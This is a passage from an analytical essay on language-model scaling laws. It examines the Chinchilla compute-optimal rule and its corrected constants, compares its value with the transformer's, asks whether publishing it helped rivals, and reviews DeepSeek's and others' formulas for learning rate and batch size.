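The batch size caused a similar problem. At half a million tokens per batch, a small model trained on its best amount of text takes only a few hundred steps, which is too few. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and β2, a setting that controls how many past steps AdamW averages over when it scales its updates. (This β2 is unrelated to the β in the loss formula.) They then got an exponent of 0.497 on RefinedWeb. Their line, fitted to budgets of at most 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, predicted a model size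 within 15% of Chinchilla's at a budget 23,000 times larger. They did this without lowering the learning rate at all during training, so DeepMind's explanation cannot be the main one.

Each flaw affected small models most and had little effect on large ones, so the flaws changed the slope of the line. A flaw that hurt every model equally would only have moved the line up or down. OpenAI's exponent described its own small runs accurately but applied poorly to the large models other companies were planning.

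### What a rival needed to know

The constants published in the Chinchilla paper were wrong and went uncorrected for two years, yet it is hard to find a large model that performed worse as a result. This may be because, at a fixed compute budget, loss rises only slowly as model size moves away from the optimum. The table assumes that Besiroglu and colleagues' refit is correct and shows how much more compute a developer with Chinchilla's budget uses than it needs to reach the same loss.

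| Tokens per parameter | Excess compute |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 18 (best) | 0% |
| 40 | 6% |
| 80 | 21% |
| 93 (the printed constants) | 26% |

Anyone within a factor of two of the best ratio of data to model size loses almost nothing. A rival could get that close knowing only that size and data should grow at the same rate and that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens had beaten one four times its size. Both facts are in the abstract of DeepMind's paper or follow from it. The third method's constants added nothing to this, and a rival that trusted them would have done worse than one that read only the first page. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports this, since it found that DeepMind's main results hold despite sizable errors in the model sizes used to derive them.

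The best ratio varies between developers. Porian and colleagues describe one group that found more tokens per parameter to be optimal. They also note that DeepSeek measured a size exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, while their own measurement was 0.518, and they suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text. A developer that wants the last few percent of efficiency has to measure its own optimum, even if others have published theirs.

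Measuring the rule takes little compute. One of Porian and colleagues' scaling experiments took 1.54 × 10^20 FLOP and the search for optimizer settings took another 2.04 × 10^20, which together equal 0.06% of Chinchilla's training compute. Their whole study, including the deliberately flawed versions, took 3.03 × 10^21 FLOP, about as much as a single run at the largest of DeepMind's nine fixed budgets. The study used 22,300 GPU-hours, so a cluster of 96 GPUs like EleutherAI's could have finished it in ten days.

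Finding the rule in 2021 would have taken more compute than these figures suggest. Porian and colleagues knew the right answer and could keep removing flaws until they reached it. A team without that knowledge might have stopped at an exponent of 0.7, believing it had roughly confirmed OpenAI's result. But even a search that used ten times as much compute would have needed only 5% of the compute for one Chinchilla run.

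### Whether the paper created new competitors

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues (2023), in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, suggest that the Chinchilla paper may have increased the number of actors able to build powerful language models. They cite only the Chinchilla paper itself as evidence. They also give the Chinchilla scaling laws as an example of a finding that a laboratory should time-stamp and keep in a private repository, by default until another team publishes something similar.

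The case for such a delay depends on how soon someone else would have found the rule, and rivals did have clues. Kaplan and colleagues mention in their discussion of related work that a 2017 study found that data should grow faster than model size, the opposite of their own result. They also point out that their formulas contradict each other at large scale, because their rule adds text so slowly that the predicted loss eventually falls below the lowest loss that amount of text allows. They put the breaking point at roughly 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Microsoft and Nvidia used about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train their 530-billion-parameter model.

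Still, nobody published a correction for 26 months, although several companies could easily have afforded the experiments. A plausible reason is that the question looked settled. OpenAI's published results fell on clean straight lines, and developers would naturally test questions that were still open. In this case, the published formula saved rivals a small search but led them to waste much more compute than the search would have used.

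So the rule took few resources to find, and most developers were not looking for it. Some may have found it and not published it. At least one developer was already near the right ratio. EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B a month before DeepMind's paper and had trained it on 470 billion tokens, or about 23 per parameter, probably because it had too few GPUs for a bigger model. Kaplan and colleagues had observed that hardware limits usually lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than Kaplan's rule advised.

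If DeepMind had not published the paper, well-funded rivals would probably have worked out the new rule within a year or two, because training runs were already expensive enough to justify checking the old one.

The rule helped potential new developers because a model a quarter the size needs a quarter of the memory, which makes it easier to fine-tune and run. For some groups, that would have made a strong model practical for the first time, but the rule does not help groups that lack a cluster.

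The Chinchilla rule also required much more text. At Kaplan and colleagues' figure of 4.3 characters per token, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens come to about 6 terabytes, roughly seven times the size of EleutherAI's Pile. DeepMind had a collection that large and did not release it. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that their rule called for far more data than developers were then using. A newcomer that took the rule seriously in 2022 would mainly have learned that it lacked enough data.

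Wasil and colleagues' cautious "may have" is about right. The paper helped developers who already had compute and could collect text. For anyone else, it supplied only one of several missing pieces, and probably the cheapest to replace.

### Who used the rule, and how quickly they left it behind

Google, DeepMind's parent company, adopted the rule within about a year. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the 2023 technical report on its PaLM 2 model replicated the finding that data and model size should grow at about the same rate, and DeepMind's paper informed the scaling of Gemini later that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* lists the switch from OpenAI's rule to DeepMind's as one reason models shrank. Epoch AI is an outside observer, though, and there is little evidence of exactly when competitors changed their plans, because most had stopped publishing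 token counts.

Release dates can mislead about whether DeepMind's paper influenced a model. Epoch AI's dataset *Training tokens per parameter* lists UL2, a 20-billion-parameter Google model, at 50 tokens per parameter in May 2022, six weeks after the paper. A run of that size was probably under way before the paper came out.

Open developers overshot the rule almost as soon as they had it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the ratios for Meta's small models:

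| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |

Like Meta, the data company Databricks took this approach with DBRX, released in March 2024. It trained the model on 12 trillion tokens, according to Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker*. That is 91 tokens per parameter, or 333 counting only the parameters active on each token.

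None of this contradicts DeepMind's rule, which minimizes loss for a given amount of *training* compute. A company with many users also pays for every token the finished model produces, and that cost rises with the number of parameters but does not depend on how long the model trained. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that laboratories that want cheap inference therefore consistently train smaller models for longer than the rule advises.

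Meta used about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens. By Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, a model with 34 billion parameters trained on 640 billion tokens would have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of that compute, but it would cost about four times as much to run. These numbers are rough because the formula relies on DeepMind's data and on runs with far fewer tokens per parameter.

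The loss formula's constants, which hardly mattered to Chinchilla's successors, matter to developers who train this way. These developers deliberately depart from the compute-optimal split, so they can't use the 20-to-1 ratio to predict how much another trillion tokens will help. They need the full formula with an accurate β. With DeepMind's unrounded constants, the formula predicts that an 8-billion-parameter model's loss falls by 0.084 when its training data grows from 1 trillion to 15 trillion tokens, while the refit predicts a drop of 0.053.

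Some people did rely on the faulty constants for such choices. Besiroglu and colleagues list a study of how to trade training cost against running cost, which had no pretraining runs of its own to check the formula against. Another example is TeenyTinyLlama, a small open model whose developers used the constants to choose its size and training time. The people who had the least money for their own experiments depended most on DeepMind's numbers, as did forecasters.

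## What the Chinchilla rule was worth beside the transformer

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, five years before DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule. Both let a developer reach the same loss with less compute, so their compute-equivalent gains can be compared. Gundlach and colleagues estimated such gains for 2012 to 2023. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget they use to represent 2023, they account for a total gain of 3,360-fold.

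| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (the earlier architecture) to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

Gains multiply and their logarithms add, so the shares are calculated from the logarithms. The total is 11.7 doublings, of which the transformer supplies 8.5 and the Chinchilla rule 1.9. The last row is roughly the product of a 1.3-fold gain, measured for four refinements to the transformer, and a 2-fold gain, estimated in the literature for mixture-of-experts models. These models use only some of their parameters on each token.

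### Small models and a long extrapolation

The researchers started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. Moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the model in a steady range helped most, cutting the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The factor was 1.67 for replacing simple gradient descent with AdamW, 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word order, and 1.17 for a newer activation function. The learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

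Even these figures probably overstate the gains from individual changes. Multiplying the separate gains of everything except the optimizer gives a predicted combined gain of 3.55x, but when the researchers reverted those components together, the difference was only 1.33x. The older parts seem to work better with each other than they do in a modern model.

None of these gains comes near the thousands, so Gundlach and colleagues turned to the LSTM. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can use every earlier token directly. They trained both at a range of small sizes and tuned the learning rate separately for each. With an assumed loss floor of 1.9, the loss above it fell with compute C as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and as C^(−0.089) for a 2017-style transformer.

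To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.33, roughly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. Researchers call a gain like this scale-dependent. Extending the two trend lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives the transformer an advantage of about 1,300 times. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so this extrapolates the trend by a factor of more than 100,000.

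### Where the 3.7 comes from

The transformer's 352-fold gain is the combined 1,300-fold gain divided by 3.7, the factor attributed to the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7 from how much compute Kaplan's rule would waste, without training any models by that rule. An error in the 3.7 would therefore change how the gain is split between the Chinchilla rule and the transformer, but not the combined 1,300.

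The calculation assumes that the Chinchilla loss formula is correct. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a developer following the version of Kaplan's rule used here would train a model with 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens and reach a loss 0.53 above the floor. With the best split between parameters and tokens, the developer would reach the same loss with 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so Kaplan's rule takes 3.7 times as much compute.

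They used the faulty constants that DeepMind printed, and their version of Kaplan's rule leaves out the adjustment for batch size, so it gives too big a model. With Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants, the gain falls to 2.4. With the batch-size adjustment, Kaplan's rule gives 30 billion parameters and 71 billion tokens, and the gain falls to 1.5.

| Compute (FLOP) | Gain with the printed constants | Gain with the refit | Gain with the refit and batch-size adjustment |
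|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 10^24 | 18 | 7.8 | 3.9 |

If the figure of 1.5 is right, the rule accounts for 5% of the total at 2023 compute and the transformer for 83%. The rule would still be worth more than the four refinements together, but less than either AdamW or the best normalization change alone. By 10^24 FLOP, the rule is worth more than every change in the ablations under all three calculations.

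The gain from the Chinchilla rule grows with compute because Kaplan's rule adds training text too slowly. Under Kaplan's rule, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of nearly three, while the best ratio hardly changes. Small developers therefore lose almost nothing by following Kaplan's rule, and the largest developers lose the most.

This also helps explain why the mistake lasted. Training Kaplan and colleagues' largest model on their largest dataset would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a scale at which the two rules perform almost equally well. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) suggests that the correction came late partly because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and partly because the sweep needed to find it was very expensive. The table supports the first reason, but the second is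 weaker, given how little compute Porian and colleagues needed.

### Two years against 8 to 16 months

An earlier estimate puts the rule's value much closer to the transformer's. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected test results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and data become more effective each year, and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. They estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2 in the preprint and raised it to 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5) in the conference version.

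They estimated the Chinchilla rule's gain separately, by comparing the loss formulas of the two papers. The gain was a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and 4 at the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. In its summary of the work, Epoch AI equates the transformer's gain with almost two years of algorithmic progress and Chinchilla's with 8 to 16 months. At one doubling every eight months, that range corresponds to gains of 2 to 4.

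By this estimate the rule was worth between a third and two-thirds as much as the transformer, compared with less than a quarter in Gundlach and colleagues' table. The ratios differ mostly because the estimates of the transformer's gain differ. Ho and colleagues assumed that a transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, which makes its gain almost constant, at 8.4 for 10^22 FLOP and 9.6 for 10^25. They also compared it with all other architectures up to 2023, not just a plain LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues let the exponents differ between architectures and found that they do, at least in tiny models. I would trust the direction of their result much more than the number 352.

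Both estimates of the rule's value assume that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan. As evidence, Ho and colleagues note that GPT-3 and PaLM trained on 1.7 and 1.44 tokens per parameter, which they consider close to Kaplan's advice. But the ratio Kaplan's rule gives changes with compute, and at PaLM's budget it is only about 0.2. The next table compares four models with the ratios from Kaplan's rule, including the batch-size adjustment. The last column uses Besiroglu and colleagues' refit to estimate what each developer would have gained from the best split between parameters and tokens.

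| Model | Parameters | Kaplan's advice for the same compute | Gain from the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 310 billion | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 440 billion | 2.0 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia's model | 530 billion | 650 billion | 2.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.7 |

All four models were smaller than the Kaplan rule recommended, and Google's PaLM was less than half the recommended size. Using the Chinchilla rule instead would have given gains of 1.6 to 2.9 times, equivalent to about 6 to 12 months of progress by Epoch AI's measure. PaLM used the most compute, but two of the other models would have gained more because Google had already departed furthest from the Kaplan rule.

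### What critics have said

Gundlach and colleagues' total depends heavily on the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents. If that gap were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total gain would be 485 or 35,860. The Chinchilla rule's share would then be 21% or 12%, so the ranking would stay the same. They reported a total of 6,930 in their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, about twice the latest figure. They also acknowledge that they found little published work on scaling LSTMs, and that better tuning might make the LSTM's curve steeper.

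Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, reviewed the work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He objects to the length of the extrapolation and the lack of experiments on data, but finds the case for scale-dependent gains fairly persuasive. He is equally critical of his own paper, which assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate. A slower rate would lengthen both of Epoch AI's figures in months by the same factor, so the ratio between them would not change.

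Mixture-of-experts models could change the ranking below the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues credit them with a constant gain of at most 2x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two scaling studies in which the gain is larger and grows with compute. One found a gain of about 7x at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found 20x at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates differ too much to settle the size of the gain, but either of the two larger ones would put mixture-of-experts ahead of the Chinchilla rule.

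The value of data is harder to compare because Gundlach and colleagues did not vary it. They take a gain of about 3 from the literature, since most older web datasets fall within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency. The comparison they rely on also claims a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. Loss on a fixed text probably understates the value of better data, because developers often choose data to improve particular skills. On this evidence, a good dataset was worth at least as much to a rival as the Chinchilla rule at 2023 compute, and possibly several times more.

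Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that an inefficient tokenizer can raise training costs by 68%. Byrnes thinks this figure comes from applying an English-only tokenizer to text in several languages. He points instead to a comparison in which a recent tokenizer compressed text by 0 to 15% more than GPT-2's, depending on the type of text.

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six of more than 40 innovations, and credited one of those left out, the Muon optimizer, with a gain of about 2x. A co-author replied that the paper set out to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate, which stops in the first half of 2023, and that many of the listed methods came later. This answers the objection for the historical accounting, but it also means that the 16% share is not evidence about which disclosures would help a rival in 2026.

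### What scale-dependence means for forecasters

Byrnes points out that Ho and colleagues' method would have recorded steady algorithmic progress even if developers had invented nothing after the transformer and only trained bigger ones, because the transformer's lead over older models widens with compute. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts models. A series of ever larger ones improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers, where the gain is a constant 2.

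A forecaster who extrapolates the historical rate of algorithmic progress into a world with a cap on compute will therefore overestimate future gains, unless new methods compensate. Forethought, working from the earlier version of the paper, calculates that algorithms had improved efficiency 21,400-fold by 2025 at the compute developers used, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. At constant compute, the doubling time lengthens from about 7 months to about 13, and the switch to transformers accounts for almost all of the 155-fold gain.

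### Why a large gain can be cheap to find

A compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure the resources needed to make a finding. With the best split of compute between model size and training data, Microsoft and Nvidia could have matched their 530-billion-parameter model using 5.7 × 10^23 fewer FLOP. That saving is about 1,600 times the compute used in one of Porian and colleagues' scaling experiments, including the search for optimizer settings.

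The gain from a new architecture also need not match the effort it took to find. Anyone who had read the transformer paper could test the idea with little compute, since a modern transformer already beats an LSTM by a factor of 7.9 at about 10^15 FLOP, which takes a modern GPU less than a minute. Thinking of it was the hard part. For lesser changes, much of the effort goes into ideas that fail. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones. A company that discloses which changes worked at scale spares its rivals those large failed experiments, and the compute-equivalent gain of the successful changes doesn't include that saving.

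## DeepSeek LLM's formulas for learning rate and batch size

A developer that has chosen a model size and an amount of text still needs a learning rate and a batch size. OpenAI had listed both for eight GPT-3 models and left readers to interpolate. In January 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published formulas instead, in its report on DeepSeek LLM, an open model with up to 67 billion parameters. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey whose authors have kept adding to it, reproduces them:

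- learning rate = 0.3118 · C^(−0.1250)
- batch size in tokens = 0.2920 · C^0.3271

Here C is the training compute in FLOP. Ten times the compute lowers the learning rate by a quarter and slightly more than doubles the batch size. Both change slowly with compute, and halving the learning rate takes 256 times as much.

To get the formulas, DeepSeek trained models with a small compute budget over a grid of learning rates and batch sizes. It kept every setting whose loss was within 0.25% of the lowest on the grid. After repeating this at larger budgets, it took logarithms and fitted one straight line to the learning rates it had kept and another to the batch sizes.

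Training the 67-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 67 billion × 2 trillion = 8.04 × 10^23 FLOP. The base-10 logarithm of this figure is 23.905.

- Learning rate: 23.905 × 0.1250 = 2.988, and 0.3118 × 10^(−2.988) = 0.00032.
- Batch size: 23.905 × 0.3271 = 7.819, and 0.2920 × 10^7.819 = 19 million tokens.

At that batch size, 2 trillion tokens take about 104,000 steps. For GPT-3's compute, the same formulas give a learning rate of 0.00036 and a batch of 14 million tokens. OpenAI used a sixth of that learning rate and less than a quarter of that batch. The smaller batch partly explains the lower learning rate, since larger batches usually tolerate higher rates. But the comparison also fits Wen and colleagues' finding that GPT-3's published rates were low.

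The largest compute budget in DeepSeek's learning-rate and batch-size experiments was 2 × 10^19 FLOP, so applying the formulas to the 67-billion-parameter model meant extrapolating to about 40,000 times as much compute. At that scale, an error of 0.01 in either formula's exponent changes the predicted learning rate or batch size by 11%. The effect of that error depends on how wide the range of good settings is.

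### What a quarter of a percent is worth

When many settings perform about equally well, which one scores best is partly luck, so a line fitted only to the best settings is unreliable. Fitting to all the near-optimal settings makes the line more stable. It also puts the formula's predictions near the middle of a broad region of good settings, so a reader can deviate from them by a fair amount without hurting performance much.

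Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured how broad the region is for batch size. The team, from the chipmaker Cerebras, trained a 610-million-parameter model on 12.1 billion tokens at eight batch sizes, with the other settings fixed. These are seven of the results:

| Batch (tokens) | Loss | Above the best |
|---|---|---|
| 129,000 | 2.595 | 1.2% |
| 258,000 | 2.570 | 0.3% |
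| 516,000 | 2.563 | 0% |
| 1.0 million | 2.573 | 0.4% |
| 2.1 million | 2.599 | 1.4% |
| 4.1 million | 2.649 | 3.4% |
| 8.3 million | 2.755 | 7.5% |

For this Cerebras run, a fourfold range of batch sizes stays within 0.4% of the best loss. DeepSeek's formula gives a batch size of about 780,000 tokens, which is inside that range. The batch-size constants carried over well here, even though Cerebras used different data and hardware from DeepSeek.

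But a small reduction in loss can take a lot of compute. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla formula, lowering loss by 0.25% takes about 4% more compute at 10^19 FLOP. For a 67-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, it takes about 20% more, because the loss is already close to its floor. A setting that counts as near-optimal in a pilot run could therefore waste a noticeable share of a large run's compute.

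This probably doesn't undermine the case for rough rules, because large models seem to be less sensitive to their settings than small ones. Porian and colleagues found that tuning lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at their smallest compute budgets but made no significant difference at their largest, which were still tiny by industrial standards. Lourie and colleagues' random searches also suggest that sensitivity falls as models grow.

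*CWM* (2025), the report on an open model for research on code, describes the range of settings within 1% of the best loss as "quite large" but adds that performance degrades rapidly outside it. Even a 1% difference in loss is large, since at the scale of DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, reducing loss by that much would take twice the compute.

So a rival gets most of the benefit from knowing roughly which learning rates and batch sizes work well, and more precise exponents add little. It can also find those settings with little compute. Porian and colleagues calculate in hindsight that they could have reached similar settings using only models of up to 57 million parameters and 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter run used about 56,000 times as much compute.

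### Operations per token, and a split that depends on the data

DeepSeek also fitted its own rule for dividing compute between model size and data. For this rule, it replaced the parameter count N with M as its measure of model size. M is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per training token, leaving out the embedding table. Training compute is then C = M·D, where D is the number of training tokens.

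The usual 6·N covers only computation that uses parameters. It leaves out the comparisons between tokens that a transformer makes in its attention step, because these multiply one token's numbers by another's and use no parameters. When each token is compared with all 4,096 in a sequence, these comparisons add about 133% to the 6·N figure for a standard model 512 numbers wide, but only 8% for one 8,192 wide. Leaving them out therefore distorts the count most for small models, as does Kaplan and colleagues' omission of the last layer.

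For this rule, DeepSeek tested eight budgets, from 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, with ten ways of splitting each. If the budgets rose in roughly threefold steps, these runs took about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.5% of the 67-billion-parameter run. For its main dataset the company got:

- M = 0.1715 · C^0.5243
- D = 5.8316 · C^0.4757

At 8.04 × 10^23 FLOP, the rule DeepSeek fitted to its own data gives a model of roughly 90 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepSeek instead trained a smaller model on more text, at about 30 tokens per parameter rather than 15, departing from the rule in the same direction as Meta did with its Llama models.

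DeepSeek attributed its higher exponent on OpenWebText2, 0.578, to the better quality of that dataset. If that is right, the best split depends on the developer's data, and a rival with different data cannot simply copy it.

DeepSeek's published numbers support Porian and colleagues' suspicion that repeated text was the cause instead. OpenWebText2 has roughly 30 billion tokens. Under DeepSeek's main rule, the best amount of text for its largest budget is 32 billion tokens, and the smaller models it tried at that budget would have needed even more. Repeated text teaches a model less than new text, so running out of new text would have hurt only the small models at large budgets, and that raises the exponent. Porian and colleagues never needed more than 10 billion tokens for their best models.

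There is still some evidence that the data matters. DeepMind's exponent was also slightly higher for code than for web text. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) argues that redundancy and gaps in a dataset can shift the balance between model size and amount of data, which would also apply to repeated text. But the OpenWebText2 result on its own is weak support for DeepSeek's explanation.

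In any case, copying the wrong split between model size and training text would waste little compute. Suppose two rules agree at one compute budget, and a developer scales up a thousandfold from there with a model-size exponent of 0.578 when the right one is 0.524. Its model would be 45% too large and trained on 31% too little text. By Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, that wastes about 5% of the compute at Chinchilla's scale. Kaplan's rule, with its exponent of 0.73, wasted far more.

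Architecture can shift the split of compute between model size and training text about as much as data does. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted the rule on the same text for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and for mixture-of-experts models. The exponent for model size was 0.542 for dense models and 0.510 for mixture-of-experts models. At 10^20 FLOP, the best mixture-of-experts model performs about 35% fewer operations per token than the best dense one and trains on 54% more text.

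### Followers took the method and refitted the constants

Tian and colleagues work at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company that trains the Ling models. They adopted DeepSeek's measure of model size, its assumption that the best settings depend mainly on compute, and the 0.25% band. Then they ran their own search, from 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, on a mixture-of-experts design with 64 experts, of which each token uses four plus one shared expert. Their formulas are:

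- learning rate = 1.1576 · C^(−0.1529)
- batch size in tokens = 0.0694 · C^0.3644

Ant's constants are very different from DeepSeek's, but the predicted settings are similar. The two learning rates are 0.0025 and 0.0020 at the bottom of Ant's range, and both are about 0.00086 at the top. The batch sizes differ by 7% at the bottom and 38% at the top. Comparing the predictions is much more informative than comparing the constants, because a change in the exponent can offset a change in the constant when a formula is fitted.

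Ant's formula gives larger batches at large scale. Tian and colleagues attribute this to how mixture-of-experts models learn. With four of 64 experts active, each expert receives on average a sixteenth of the tokens in a batch, so the batch must be bigger to give each expert a reliable signal. They checked the fit by predicting the best settings at 3 × 10^20 FLOP from runs of up to 10^20 FLOP, and the fit held for designs that activate between 4.7% and 10.9% of their experts.

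Porian and colleagues also took their tuning method from DeepSeek, but they related learning rate and batch size to model size instead of compute. Their batch sizes were within 60% of DeepSeek's, but their learning rates were two to three times as high, possibly because of a difference in weight decay. For a model with 108 million parameters, they recommend a learning rate of 0.0047, while DeepSeek's formula gives 0.0017. Their rate falls faster with scale, so at 67 billion parameters it would be only about 40% higher than DeepSeek's.

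The next table compares the exponents of four fits. Those for Porian and colleagues are based on the assumption that the best model size grows as the square root of compute.

| Fit | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | −0.125 | 0.327 |
| Porian and colleagues | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| Tian and colleagues | −0.153 | 0.364 |
| *CWM* | −0.177 | 0.231 |

If all four started from the same settings at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, then at the compute of DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model the highest learning rate would be 1.5 times the lowest, and the largest batch size 2.9 times the smallest. Differences that large start to matter, so a developer has good reason to run its own sweep before a large run.

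*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on Ant's Ling 2.0 models, which have up to a trillion parameters, cites DeepSeek for how learning rate and batch size depend on compute, but fits new constants. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) also fits its own learning rates and batch sizes against compute.

None of these groups used DeepSeek's formulas in place of a sweep, though the formulas may have let them run a narrower one. Ant searched learning rates over only a fourfold range and batch sizes over an eightfold range, and DeepSeek's formulas would have placed that search in about the right region. The saving would have been small, because the full experiment already took little compute.

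A rival that read Ant's paper would gain far more from the model design than from the learning rate. Ant's mixture-of-experts model, with 0.85 billion active parameters, matched a dense model with 6.1 billion after both had trained on a trillion tokens, and it used less than a seventh of the compute. Ant did need well-tuned settings to make that comparison fair.

### Compute may be the wrong variable

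Bergsma and colleagues tested whether the best batch size depends on compute. They trained about 400 models on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter and found that the best batch size instead depends on the number of training tokens, D, growing roughly as D^0.4 regardless of model size.

Both rules can fit the same data if every model has about the same number of tokens per parameter, because tokens and compute then rise together. They give different batch sizes when a developer trains a small model on far more tokens per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 16.75 trillion tokens uses the same compute as DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter one, so DeepSeek's formula gives both a batch of 19 million tokens. Bergsma and colleagues' rule gives the smaller model a batch more than twice as large as the bigger one's.

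They nevertheless judged DeepSeek's values generally good because, for modern model sizes, most of the values fall between the batch size with the lowest loss and the critical batch size. At the critical size, a model needs twice as much text to reach a given loss as it would, in theory, with very small batches. Training near the upper end of this wide range wastes compute but finishes sooner, since more machines can work at once, so some developers will choose it deliberately.

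### What DeepSeek publishes now

DeepSeek's recent reports give the finished models' settings but no formula for choosing them. The pretraining section of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists learning rates, batch sizes and token counts for two mixture-of-experts models, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) does the same for a third. The next table compares these settings with the values the 2024 formulas give for the same compute, and with the batch sizes from Ant's formula. For V4.1-Flash, the table uses the 16 billion parameters that are active when the model generates text.

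| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 49 billion | 16 billion |
| Training tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion | 45 trillion |
| Learning rate, 2024 formula | 0.00028 | 0.00023 | 0.00026 |
| Learning rate, reported | 0.00027 | 0.00020 | 0.00026 |
| Batch, 2024 formula | 28 million | 44 million | 33 million |
| Batch, Ant's formula | 54 million | 88 million | 66 million |
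| Batch, reported | 75.5 million | 94.4 million | 100.6 million |

The learning rates match well, even though DeepSeek fitted the formula to AdamW and now trains most parameters with the Muon optimizer. DeepSeek rescales Muon's updates so that it can reuse AdamW learning rates, which may explain part of the match. The company may still be using the old formula or one derived from it. But the formula gives nearly the same learning rate for all three models, and a rival that picked 0.00025 for all of them would have been within 25% each time.

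The batches are two to three times as large as the formula gives. Both later findings predict that the formula would give too small a batch here, because these are mixture-of-experts models trained on far more tokens per parameter than DeepSeek LLM. A rival that applied the 2024 formulas today would get a reasonable learning rate but a much smaller batch than DeepSeek uses.

DeepSeek evidently still runs small experiments to plan large ones. The V4.1-Flash report says DeepSeek used a "scaling ladder" over model size and training data to guide its choice of data, but the pretraining section does not give the results. Alibaba's Qwen team disclosed even less about its settings. According to Bergsma and colleagues, its Qwen2.5 report mentions a study of how the best learning rate and batch size change with model size and data, but gives no further details. By November 2026, explicit formulas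 had become scarce. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex found only one for the learning rate among the public reports it reviewed, and that one was not DeepSeek's.

A list of final settings still helps a rival that wants to train a similar model, as GPT-3's list did. It helps forecasters less, because they also need the losses of the smaller runs to tell how quickly DeepSeek's models improve with scale. They can still calculate a model's training compute from its active parameters and token count.

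## Tuning a small model and keeping its settings with maximal update parametrization

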